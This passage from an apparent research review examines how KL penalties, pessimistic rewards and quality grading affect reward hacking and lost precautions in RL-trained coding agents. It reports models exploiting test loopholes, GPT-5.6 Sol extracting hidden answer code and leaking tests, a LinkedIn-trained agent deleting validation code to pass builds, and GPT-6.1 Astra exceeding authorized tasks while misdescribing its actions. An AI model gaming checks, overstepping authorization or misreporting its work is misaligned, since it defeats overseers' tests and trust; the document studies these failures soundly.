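| Training | Accuracy, training prompt | Accuracy, average of four prompts | Hacking, training prompt |
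|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.0% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| Reward only | 45.4% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Reward with a KL penalty | 40.7% | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| Reward with persona-preserving regularization | 44.2% | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Without a penalty, about half the answers were hacks, even under a system prompt that forbade hacking (53.6%). The ordinary KL penalty, with β at 0.05, removed the hacking but also nearly two-thirds of the accuracy gain under the training prompt. The loss of accuracy is less certain than the drop in hacking, because accuracy without a penalty had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across runs.

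The reweighting formula does not predict this zero. An honest attempt solves the problem about 40% of the time, so it earns 1.2 points on average for correctness, while a hack earns 3. At β = 0.05, the 1.8-point advantage multiplies the odds of hacking by exp(1.8/0.05) = exp(36), or about 4 × 10^15. GRPO rescales rewards, so the real factor will differ, but a hack that the starting model produced once in a million times should still dominate at the optimum.

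The penalty probably worked by delaying the model's discovery of the loophole. A model that stays close to its starting point rarely samples the loophole, so training has few hacks to reinforce. A run produced only about 51,000 answers, and the model might have found the loophole in a longer one. Zhao and colleagues report only one weight for the ordinary penalty in their comparison, so a weaker penalty might also have kept more of the accuracy.

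Their alternative came from a study of how far behaviour learned under one system prompt spreads to others. They had noticed that it spread more widely when the training prompt resembled the model's default, the helpful assistant that appears when there is no system prompt. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026, when it rewarded creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona and its chatbot began to mention goblins outside that persona.

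*Persona-preserving regularization* applies the KL penalty only to answers the model gives with no system prompt, so the penalty does not limit how much the model can change under the training prompt. In the coding test, this method kept about five-sixths of the accuracy gain under the training prompt and removed almost all the hacking. The researchers also varied the weight of the penalty from 0.01 to 1. Hacking stayed at or below 0.7% under the four ordinary prompts at every weight, while larger weights reduced accuracy. Under a fifth prompt, which described the loophole and encouraged its use, the hacking rate was 7.6% at the smallest weight.

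Surprisingly, hacking vanished under the training prompt, which the penalty didn't cover. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model tries, and that preserving the default behaviour made the model less likely to try the loophole under any prompt. Their experiments with supervised fine-tuning fit this account. When the training examples directly taught Qwen3-4B to cheat, it cheated under the training prompt in 74.2% of answers with the penalty and 69.0% without it. Under other prompts, the penalty cut cheating from 69.5% to 10.7%.

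Copying the database is a precaution that lowers the score. The supervised result suggests that if training often samples outputs that skip the copy, the model could learn to skip it under the training prompt and keep it under the default one. Whether a user got the copy would then depend on the deploying company's system prompt. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this kind of precaution.

One experiment trained a model under a prompt that allowed the loophole. Anthropic had used this kind of permission against the wider misconduct that followed cheating. The model still hacked in 42.7% of answers under the ordinary programming prompt and 23.3% with no system prompt. Its accuracy, averaged over the four prompts, was slightly below the starting model's. The experiment didn't measure the wider misconduct.

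### Fixing the reward instead

If the penalty mainly guards against wrong rewards, a better reward model might make it unnecessary. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried this for summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. For each post, they drew 64 summaries from the starting language model and picked the one an ordinary reward model scored highest, which is the kind of summary a model hacking the reward would move toward. They then adjusted the reward model to score that summary lower relative to one from a reference model, while keeping it able to predict the human comparisons.

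Next they trained a one-billion-parameter language model against each reward model, with and without a KL penalty. A larger model judged the results against human-written summaries.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
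| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Removing the penalty was disastrous with the ordinary reward model but helped with the pessimistic one, which then did about as well as the ordinary method with its penalty. Xu and colleagues conclude that the penalty rules out some good policies simply because they are far from the starting model.

The trained model's distance from the reference is still a concern for inherited habits. At a divergence of 114 nats, its typical summary is about 10^49 times more probable under the trained model than under the reference. The judge compared summaries for quality, so any habit it didn't notice could change without affecting its verdict. A pessimistic reward model is more cautious about answers that the human comparisons don't cover, but it learns from the same comparisons as the ordinary one. If the people who made them never saw what happens when a precaution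 is missing, neither reward model can score its absence.

*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025) also proposes more cautious training, with two "pessimistic" objectives as substitutes for two standard methods, DPO and REINFORCE. The researchers tuned the standard methods for the best results, as judged by a Gemini model, on summarization and a helpful-assistant task. Both needed strong KL penalties to avoid reward hacking.

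Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward unchanged but change which high-scoring solutions training favors. They argue that hacked rewards tend to be sharp peaks, where a small change in the model's parameters makes the score drop. For example, a judge gives a top score to one odd arrangement of brackets and a low score to a slightly different one. Gradient regularization penalizes the squared size of the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the parameters change. This steers training toward flatter regions, where the score is less sensitive to such changes.

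Estimating this penalty requires a second gradient calculation at slightly shifted parameters. In the maths experiments, this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it takes to generate the answers.

Another experiment tested gradient regularization with reward models on general instructions, after a search for the best setting of each method. A Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters beat the reference answers 26.3% of the time before reinforcement learning. Afterward, it beat them 44.2% of the time with no penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. The methods ranked in the same order for the smaller models, except that the smallest model gained nothing without a penalty.

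Flatness can help identify which high scores are mistakes, but not which habits people need. Skipping the database copy saves a little time on every job, however the model words its commands, so the gain is broad and flat. Gradient regularization has no reference model and would not resist that change. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that their method could lead a model into flat regions where the reward is wrong.

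Ma and colleagues use the frozen starting model as an editor. They show it each answer from the model in training and ask it to correct errors and repeat everything else word for word. The model in training then learns from the corrected version through an extra supervised loss. Good answers come back unchanged, so the loss adds almost no constraint on them. On four programming benchmarks, this approach scored 30.8% higher on average, in relative terms, than DAPO alone.

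An editor trained partly on human text could add the database copy to an answer that had left out this precaution. However, Ma and colleagues use a corrected answer only if it earns a higher reward than the original, because the editor sometimes makes answers worse. An answer with the copy restored would earn the same reward or less, so training would ignore the correction. The same rule excludes every other improvement that the reward doesn't measure.

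### A stricter start and more hacking

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a stricter penalty in the first stage of training made the second stage less safe. They first trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at β values of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38, where β plays the same role as the weight of a KL penalty. They then trained each version by reinforcement learning on grade-school maths, with the average score of three small reward models trained on general chat preferences as the reward.

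To measure hacking, they divided the reward and the true accuracy by their starting values, then summed the amount by which the reward exceeded the accuracy over the whole run. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, rising with the strictness of the first stage. They suggest that strict training makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves fewer ways to raise the reward without hacking in the second stage.

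The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six. The second stage included a penalty that also grew with β, so the comparison changed two things at once. The measure was also unstable. In the run with the lowest β, the gap between reward and accuracy reached about minus three million at one point, and the total ignores negative gaps.

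The proposed explanation also has a problem. Entropy measures how varied a model's next words are, and all three versions had almost the same entropy before the second stage, at 0.81 to 0.82. By the reweighting formula, a larger β should keep a model closer to its reference, which normally leaves its next words more varied. Sahoo and colleagues claim that entropy falls as β increases, but their proof shows it rising.

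The question is still a good one, because the second stage used the model from the first stage as its reference. A KL penalty keeps a model close to its reference, so a strict penalty in the second stage preserves any habits that the first stage distorted and can't restore any that it removed.

### Two robots

Robot experiments make it easier to see what a reward leaves out, because a robot that can no longer do its task visibly fails. In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to imitate human demonstrations and then fine-tuned them on people's preferences. In one task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The researchers added a preference that the robot's tip stay out of one corner of the workspace. A person compared 1,024 pairs of positions, and the researchers trained a reward model on the answers. The reward depended only on the position of the tip,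 not on the block.

With a large KL weight, the robot hardly changed its behaviour. With a small one, it followed the new preference but got much worse at moving the block to the target. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the robot forgetting its original task, which was no longer part of the reward. At an intermediate weight, the robot always followed the new preference and still succeeded in 90% of attempts, compared with 98% before. It took about twice as many steps because it had to go around the forbidden area.

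The results differed when the preference helped with the task. In a second simulation, a robot arm stacks one block on another, and people preferred the blocks to be centred or their edges to line up. Fine-tuning for centred blocks cut the final distance between their centres from 3.9 to 0.9 centimetres and raised the success rate from 88% to 92%. Fine-tuning for aligned edges raised it to 96%. A well-placed block is less likely to fall, so the reward indirectly measured success. Chen and colleagues report that the KL weight had a more complicated effect here than in the pushing task.

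DPPO, which Ren and colleagues published in 2024, fine-tunes the same kind of robot policy by reinforcement learning, but its reward comes from the original task. The robot can improve without a KL penalty toward its starting policy, because forgetting the task would lower its reward. Chen and colleagues say this difference is why their method needs the penalty and DPPO does not.

The pushing reward left out the task itself, so only the penalty preserved it. DPPO's reward has a less obvious omission, the way the robot moves, such as how hard it presses or how near it passes to a person. Human demonstrators attend to these things without thinking, but a success rate doesn't measure them. A rising success rate is therefore good evidence that a robot can still do its task, but weak evidence that it still moves as carefully as its demonstrators. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks is closer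 to DPPO, since the tests measure whether the program works and seldom how the programmer wrote it.

### What one setting can select

In both the coding test and the pushing task, a strong penalty suppressed the unwanted change along with much of the wanted change. This follows from the reweighting formula, which does not distinguish between changes people would want and changes they wouldn't.

Suppose a model is given a difficult database job and copies the database first in 90% of its outputs. Copying lowers the chance of success by ten points, say from 40% to 30%. The model also uses a better method in one of every 1,000 outputs, whether or not it makes the copy. The table gives the best policy at several values of β, for a method that raises the chance of success by 50 points and for one that raises it by 20.

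| β | Outputs with the copy | Outputs with the method, if it adds 50 points | Outputs with the method, if it adds 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 96% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 6% | more than 99.9% | 96% |

A developer can find a tolerable compromise near β = 0.05 for the 50-point method, but not for the 20-point method. In general, a method that adds G to the reward and starts with probability p becomes the usual one only if β is below G / ln((1 − p)/p). A habit that lowers the reward by c and starts with share a remains the usual one only if β is above c / ln(a/(1 − a)). Here, the copy remains the usual one only if β is above 0.046. The 50-point method becomes the usual one only if β is below 0.072, so both conditions can be met between 0.046 and 0.072. The 20-point method requires β below 0.029, so no value of β meets both conditions.

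The total divergence doesn't help a developer tell the two changes apart. At β = 0.05, adopting the 50-point method adds 6.4 nats, while cutting the copy from 90% to 55% of outputs adds 0.4. Most of the penalty comes from the improvement, because the pretrained model rarely used the better method. A fixed KL budget, like the one Cohen and colleagues gave their agents, has the same limitation, because it counts a nat from losing a precaution the same as a nat from learning a skill.

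Changing the reference policy can do more than changing β. Suppose the developers first show the model examples of the 20-point method, written by people who also make the copy, until it uses the method in 10% of its outputs. The method then only needs β to be below 0.091, so a compromise value of β exists again. At β = 0.07, both the method and the copy appear in about two-thirds of outputs. Closing the rest of the gap requires changing the reward. Adding 0.1 points for making the copy would offset the reward it loses and keep it at 90% at any β, but someone has to know that the copy matters before they can reward it.

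## Studies of coding agents at work

Model developers can reward a habit only if someone knows that it matters, and in software the people who know are often easy to find. A project's *maintainers* decide which proposed changes to accept into its code, and they look for clarity, documentation and consistency with the rest of the project. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks usually rewards passing automatic tests. Comparing test results with maintainers' decisions on the same changes therefore shows how much of the work this reward leaves out.

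### What maintainers rejected

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, made this comparison in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, where an agent succeeds if its change passes the project's tests. Four active maintainers from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects reviewed 296 agent-written changes for 95 of the problems. The researchers did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. The agents ran on five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

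A little over half of the agents' attempts passed the tests, but the maintainers would have merged only about a fifth, a gap of 35 percentage points. To adjust for the maintainers' strictness, METR also gave them 47 changes that people had originally written for these problems and that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only about 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% became 50%. After the adjustment, the gap was 24 points on average.

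The margin of error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which comes from a small sample, but changing that figure by seven points would change the gap by only about three. The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable, and about 85% of the human changes were at least 80% of the way there. By the same standard, the agents still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so the gap doesn't come only from maintainers being fussy about finishing touches.

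The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection: the change did not work, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. METR published the breakdown as a chart, without counts for each reason. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul notes that maintainers rarely rejected a change for breaking other code, and he considers some of the quality verdicts personal opinion. The gap therefore overstates how far the code falls short of craft standards, because it includes broken code that passed the tests.

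The comparison with human developers is also uneven. Developers usually revise a change after reviewers comment on it, while each agent had one attempt and no feedback, so the researchers do not claim that agents cannot meet the maintainers' standards. They were lenient in other ways, telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests and removing debugging files that the agents had left behind, so the study could not record either problem.

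The results do not suggest that code quality fell steadily from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had more functional faults that the tests missed. With Claude Opus 4, more of the rejected changes failed mainly because of poor quality, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality. Developers were expanding reward training over this period, so quality should have fallen if more of this training always reduced it. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, but the two companies' training differs in too many ways to identify the cause.

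Counting only the main reason for each rejection can also mislead, because a change that doesn't work is counted as a functional failure even if it is also badly written. If the next model writes working code in the same bad style, the number of rejections for quality rises, although the style is no worse.

The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments seemed to widen by about ten points a year. When the researchers kept only models that were the strongest at their release, the figure fell to four points, with a standard error of twelve. The newest model in the study is now a year old. *FrontierCode* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest part of a newer benchmark, which also assesses whether a maintainer would merge the change. Cognition published that benchmark in June 2026 with more than 20 maintainers from 36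 projects. Results on its hardest problems are weak evidence about ordinary work, but they suggest that newer models have not closed the gap.

### What working code left out

METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, an earlier and much smaller study, describes the missing craft standards in more detail. Its 18 tasks came from two large open-source projects and had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task several times without seeing the original developer's tests, and passed them in 38% of its runs. The researchers reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and judged that none could be merged without further work.

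| Fault | 4 changes that passed the tests | 11 changes that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 50% | 64% |

All four working changes lacked adequate tests, and three of the four fell short on documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed the tests so that it was acceptable, about a third of the time a developer had taken to do the whole task. They describe these estimates as rough, and the original developers did not make them.

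"Missing" is too simple a word for some of the faults. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a string without splitting an emoji made of several characters. The human developer's version called an existing function to count the characters as a reader would see them. The agent wrote its own helper instead of reusing existing code, but it kept the habit of documentation by putting a descriptive comment above the helper. It also began by checking the type of each input, a precaution absent from the human version.

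Apart from the faults in function, working and failing changes had much the same problems. If that was also true of the model before reward training, rewarding it for passing tests would have done little to remove documentation, because under the reweighting formula a habit that is equally common in successful and failed outputs keeps its share. But the four successes are too few to rely on, and they come from a model that had already finished training, while the formula depends on how the habits and the score were related at the start.

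Agents and people may also need different coding standards. METR suggests that documentation and formatting could matter less to an AI that remembers more and types faster, though it thinks this fairly unlikely because such standards help any project as it grows. The standards are also useful as shared conventions, since a change that follows the project's usual layout is easier for later readers to understand. As long as some of those readers are people, agents cannot safely drop the conventions on their own.

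### A score that depends on how cheating counts

Tests can also fail to measure working code when an agent exploits them. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and tried to estimate its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had run in the same basic agent set-up. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put hidden code that revealed the tests into its intermediate submissions.

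| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post, though the researchers say the review did not change their conclusions.

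The spread shows that an automatic score can mean very different things once a model looks for ways around the task. The evaluation does not show how GPT-5.6 Sol acquired this tendency, because it did not include a version of the model from before reward training. The experiments on the spillover from cheating did show that such training can teach a model to exploit coding tests. METR also believes that the prompts in the agent set-up and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat.

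In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model went beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform and did not always describe its actions accurately, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* mentions other OpenAI agents that crossed their boundaries in 2026 and says the company still has to investigate what caused Astra's regression.

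### Other explanations for the same faults

None of these studies compares a model before and after reward training, so they do not establish that this training caused the agents to lose human habits of care. Reward training is a plausible cause, because Astra had also become better at finishing tasks, and a reward for finishing favours an agent that presses on over one that stops to ask. But several other causes could produce the same faults.

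An agent's behaviour depends partly on the program around the model, which developers call the *harness*. It supplies the instructions and tools and decides when the agent may try again. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Claude Opus 4.6 on a benchmark of command-line tasks, where the model solved 58.0% of the tasks in one harness and 79.8% in another. Gorinova and colleagues work for Tessl, a company with its own interest in the tools around models, but the scores come from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The scores measure success on tests rather than craft, so they don't show that a better harness would make an agent add documentation. Still, because the harness can change results this much, observing an agent's behaviour in one harness is a poor way to learn what its model was trained to do.

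Agents may also miss a project's standards because their instructions don't specify them. Some evidence suggests that simply asking for good code isn't enough. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies and tested ten techniques on four models. When a model had one attempt, a prompt asking for good code increased the number of problems that an automatic code analyser found and barely changed the code's complexity. Kadam also describes an experiment in which agents repeatedly extended their own programs. In most runs, the code became more verbose and its structure worsened. Guidance about quality improved the initial code but didn't slow the decline.

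Like the teacher that kept sending empty turns, an agent that reads its own untidy code may continue in the same style, even if its model has had no reward training.

Kadam had models write several answers and kept the best, ranking them mainly by the analyser's findings. With the same number of calls, this matched or beat prompting, planning and self-correction in most comparisons, including on measures not used in the ranking. The models could therefore already write better code than they typically did. Pretrained models are also inconsistent in this way, so later training is not necessarily the cause.

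Coding models were already writing insecure code before developers trained them with rewards for passing tests. Kadam cites a study in which Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant built on a model trained to predict public code, tasks that invited well-known security mistakes. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. In another study, researchers tested Copilot in situations where human programmers had once introduced a vulnerability, and it repeated the mistake more often than it produced the later fix.

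The faults could also come from weak skill, in which case they should become rarer as models improve. Kadam compared thirteen current models and found that more capable models wrote more maintainable and secure code, but not more efficient code. This is evidence against the idea that heavier reward training always lowers code quality. The evidence is weak because more capable models also differ in size and data, and their developers may already reward quality directly.

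### Comparing stages of training

A few studies hold the model fixed and change the training. The clearest loss of a precaution appears in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025), in which Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues at LinkedIn trained the open model Qwen3-32B to repair failed software builds, using about 1,000 problems from the company's projects. They applied SFT on successful repairs, then reinforcement learning. In the full system, a repair succeeded if the software built and a language-model judge confirmed that the change had not reduced test coverage. That system was too slow for reinforcement learning, so the researchers trained in a simpler version without the judge and checked some of the results by hand.

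After 1,000 training steps, the agent repaired 24% of the test problems, compared with 17% for the original model. It also worked in a narrower way. The original model searched for files, read them, wrote a change, tried the build and sometimes consulted an internal knowledge base. After training, 71% of the agent's actions were build attempts and 14% were upgrades to the external packages a project uses, leaving 15% for the other eight tools. Zhu and colleagues liken this to expert behaviour. This approach suits their data, in which 81% of the errors involved such packages. It may suit other errors less well, since the agent did little better than the original model in the full system.

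The researchers then extended the training to 3,000 steps. The success rate rose to 65%, which the agent achieved by removing validation code, the part of a project that checks for problems. The reward counted successful builds and no longer included the judge that looked for this kind of damage. This fits the theory's prediction that precautions disappear when they stand between an agent and its reward.

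This was one run, and Zhu and colleagues do not say how often the agent removed the checks or how well the software worked afterwards. They also started from a finished assistant, so the experiment does not show what happened to habits learned from human text. It does show that the fault appeared after longer training on a reward that did not account for it, an order of events that cannot be established by observing deployed agents.

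*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) found no loss of human conventions when the reward was for correct fixes. It compared versions of a coding agent on 270 problems not used in training, and all versions started from the same SFT model. In the table, verification precision measures how well the agent checks its work.

| Training | Solved at first attempt | Verification precision |
|---|---|---|
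| SFT only | 35.2% | 26.8 |
| Reward for correctness | 39.6% | 28.5 |
| Correctness and verification | 40.7% | 38.4 |
| Same, with credit assigned to individual tokens | 43.0% | 41.7 |

Training on correctness alone left verification roughly unchanged, while rewarding verification raised it substantially. Assigning credit to individual tokens added about three more points. When the researchers shuffled that credit as a control, the score was 31.5, which was worse than with no token-level credit. The score measures precision, so it could rise even if an agent checked less often.

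The two results are compatible. Checks that an agent writes for itself can help it find a correct fix, and they seldom prevent it from passing the tests. At LinkedIn, the validation code was part of what had to succeed, so deleting it raised the score. Training affected each kind of checking according to its effect on the reward, though both would look like "verification" to someone watching the finished agent.

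### Adding quality to the reward

Developers can use a model to score aspects of code quality that tests don't measure. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, did this at Xiaomi with MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a 310-billion-parameter model. During training, the model makes 16 attempts at each task. A reward based on tests alone gives every passing attempt the same credit, however untidy the change. Their method adds a grading agent that compares the attempts and ranks those that passed, judging whether each change addresses the cause of the problem, stays within the task and follows the project's conventions.

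Suppose four of the 16 attempts pass. Each starts with a credit of 0.75, which is its reward of 1 minus the group's average of 0.25. If the grader judges two of them strong and two middling, it might multiply their credits by 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.4. The method then scales all four up so that they still add up to 3, giving credits of about 0.95, 0.86, 0.81 and 0.38. Lowering credit for poor quality without this scaling made training unstable. Failed attempts keep their negative credit, so passing the tests still matters most. In the reweighting formula, the ranking connects craft standards to the reward, which equal credit did not.

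Dong and colleagues trained two copies of the same SFT model, one with this method and one on tests alone. At the last point where both were still training, a separate judge, Claude Opus 5, rated the new method's code changes 4.03 out of 5 for quality on average, against 3.70 for tests alone. The new method also gave a higher pass rate on a benchmark of long software tasks, 62.2% against 50.2%, partly because the tests-only run had fallen from 58.5%.

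They do not report the quality of the SFT model before reinforcement learning. Training on tests alone may have lowered it to 3.70, or may have raised it by less than training with the quality ranking did. The judge also applied the same five criteria that the grader had used in training. Its scores show that the model learned to meet those criteria, but a maintainer might value other things. Dong and colleagues' system can also adjust rewards according to length, which could reduce the quality of the work if a model shortens its output by leaving out explanations and tests.

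Other developers add an automatic analyser instead of a judge. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) reports that combining tests with a program that looks for faults such as security vulnerabilities produced better code. An analyser covers only the faults its designers included, and a model can exploit it as it exploits tests. Kadam's review found cases in which reinforcement learning against a single measure of quality taught models to write trivial code, in which the analyser finds no faults.

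To tell such an exploit from an improvement, researchers need to measure something the reward did not include. Only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any aspect of quality beyond the one they were meant to improve.
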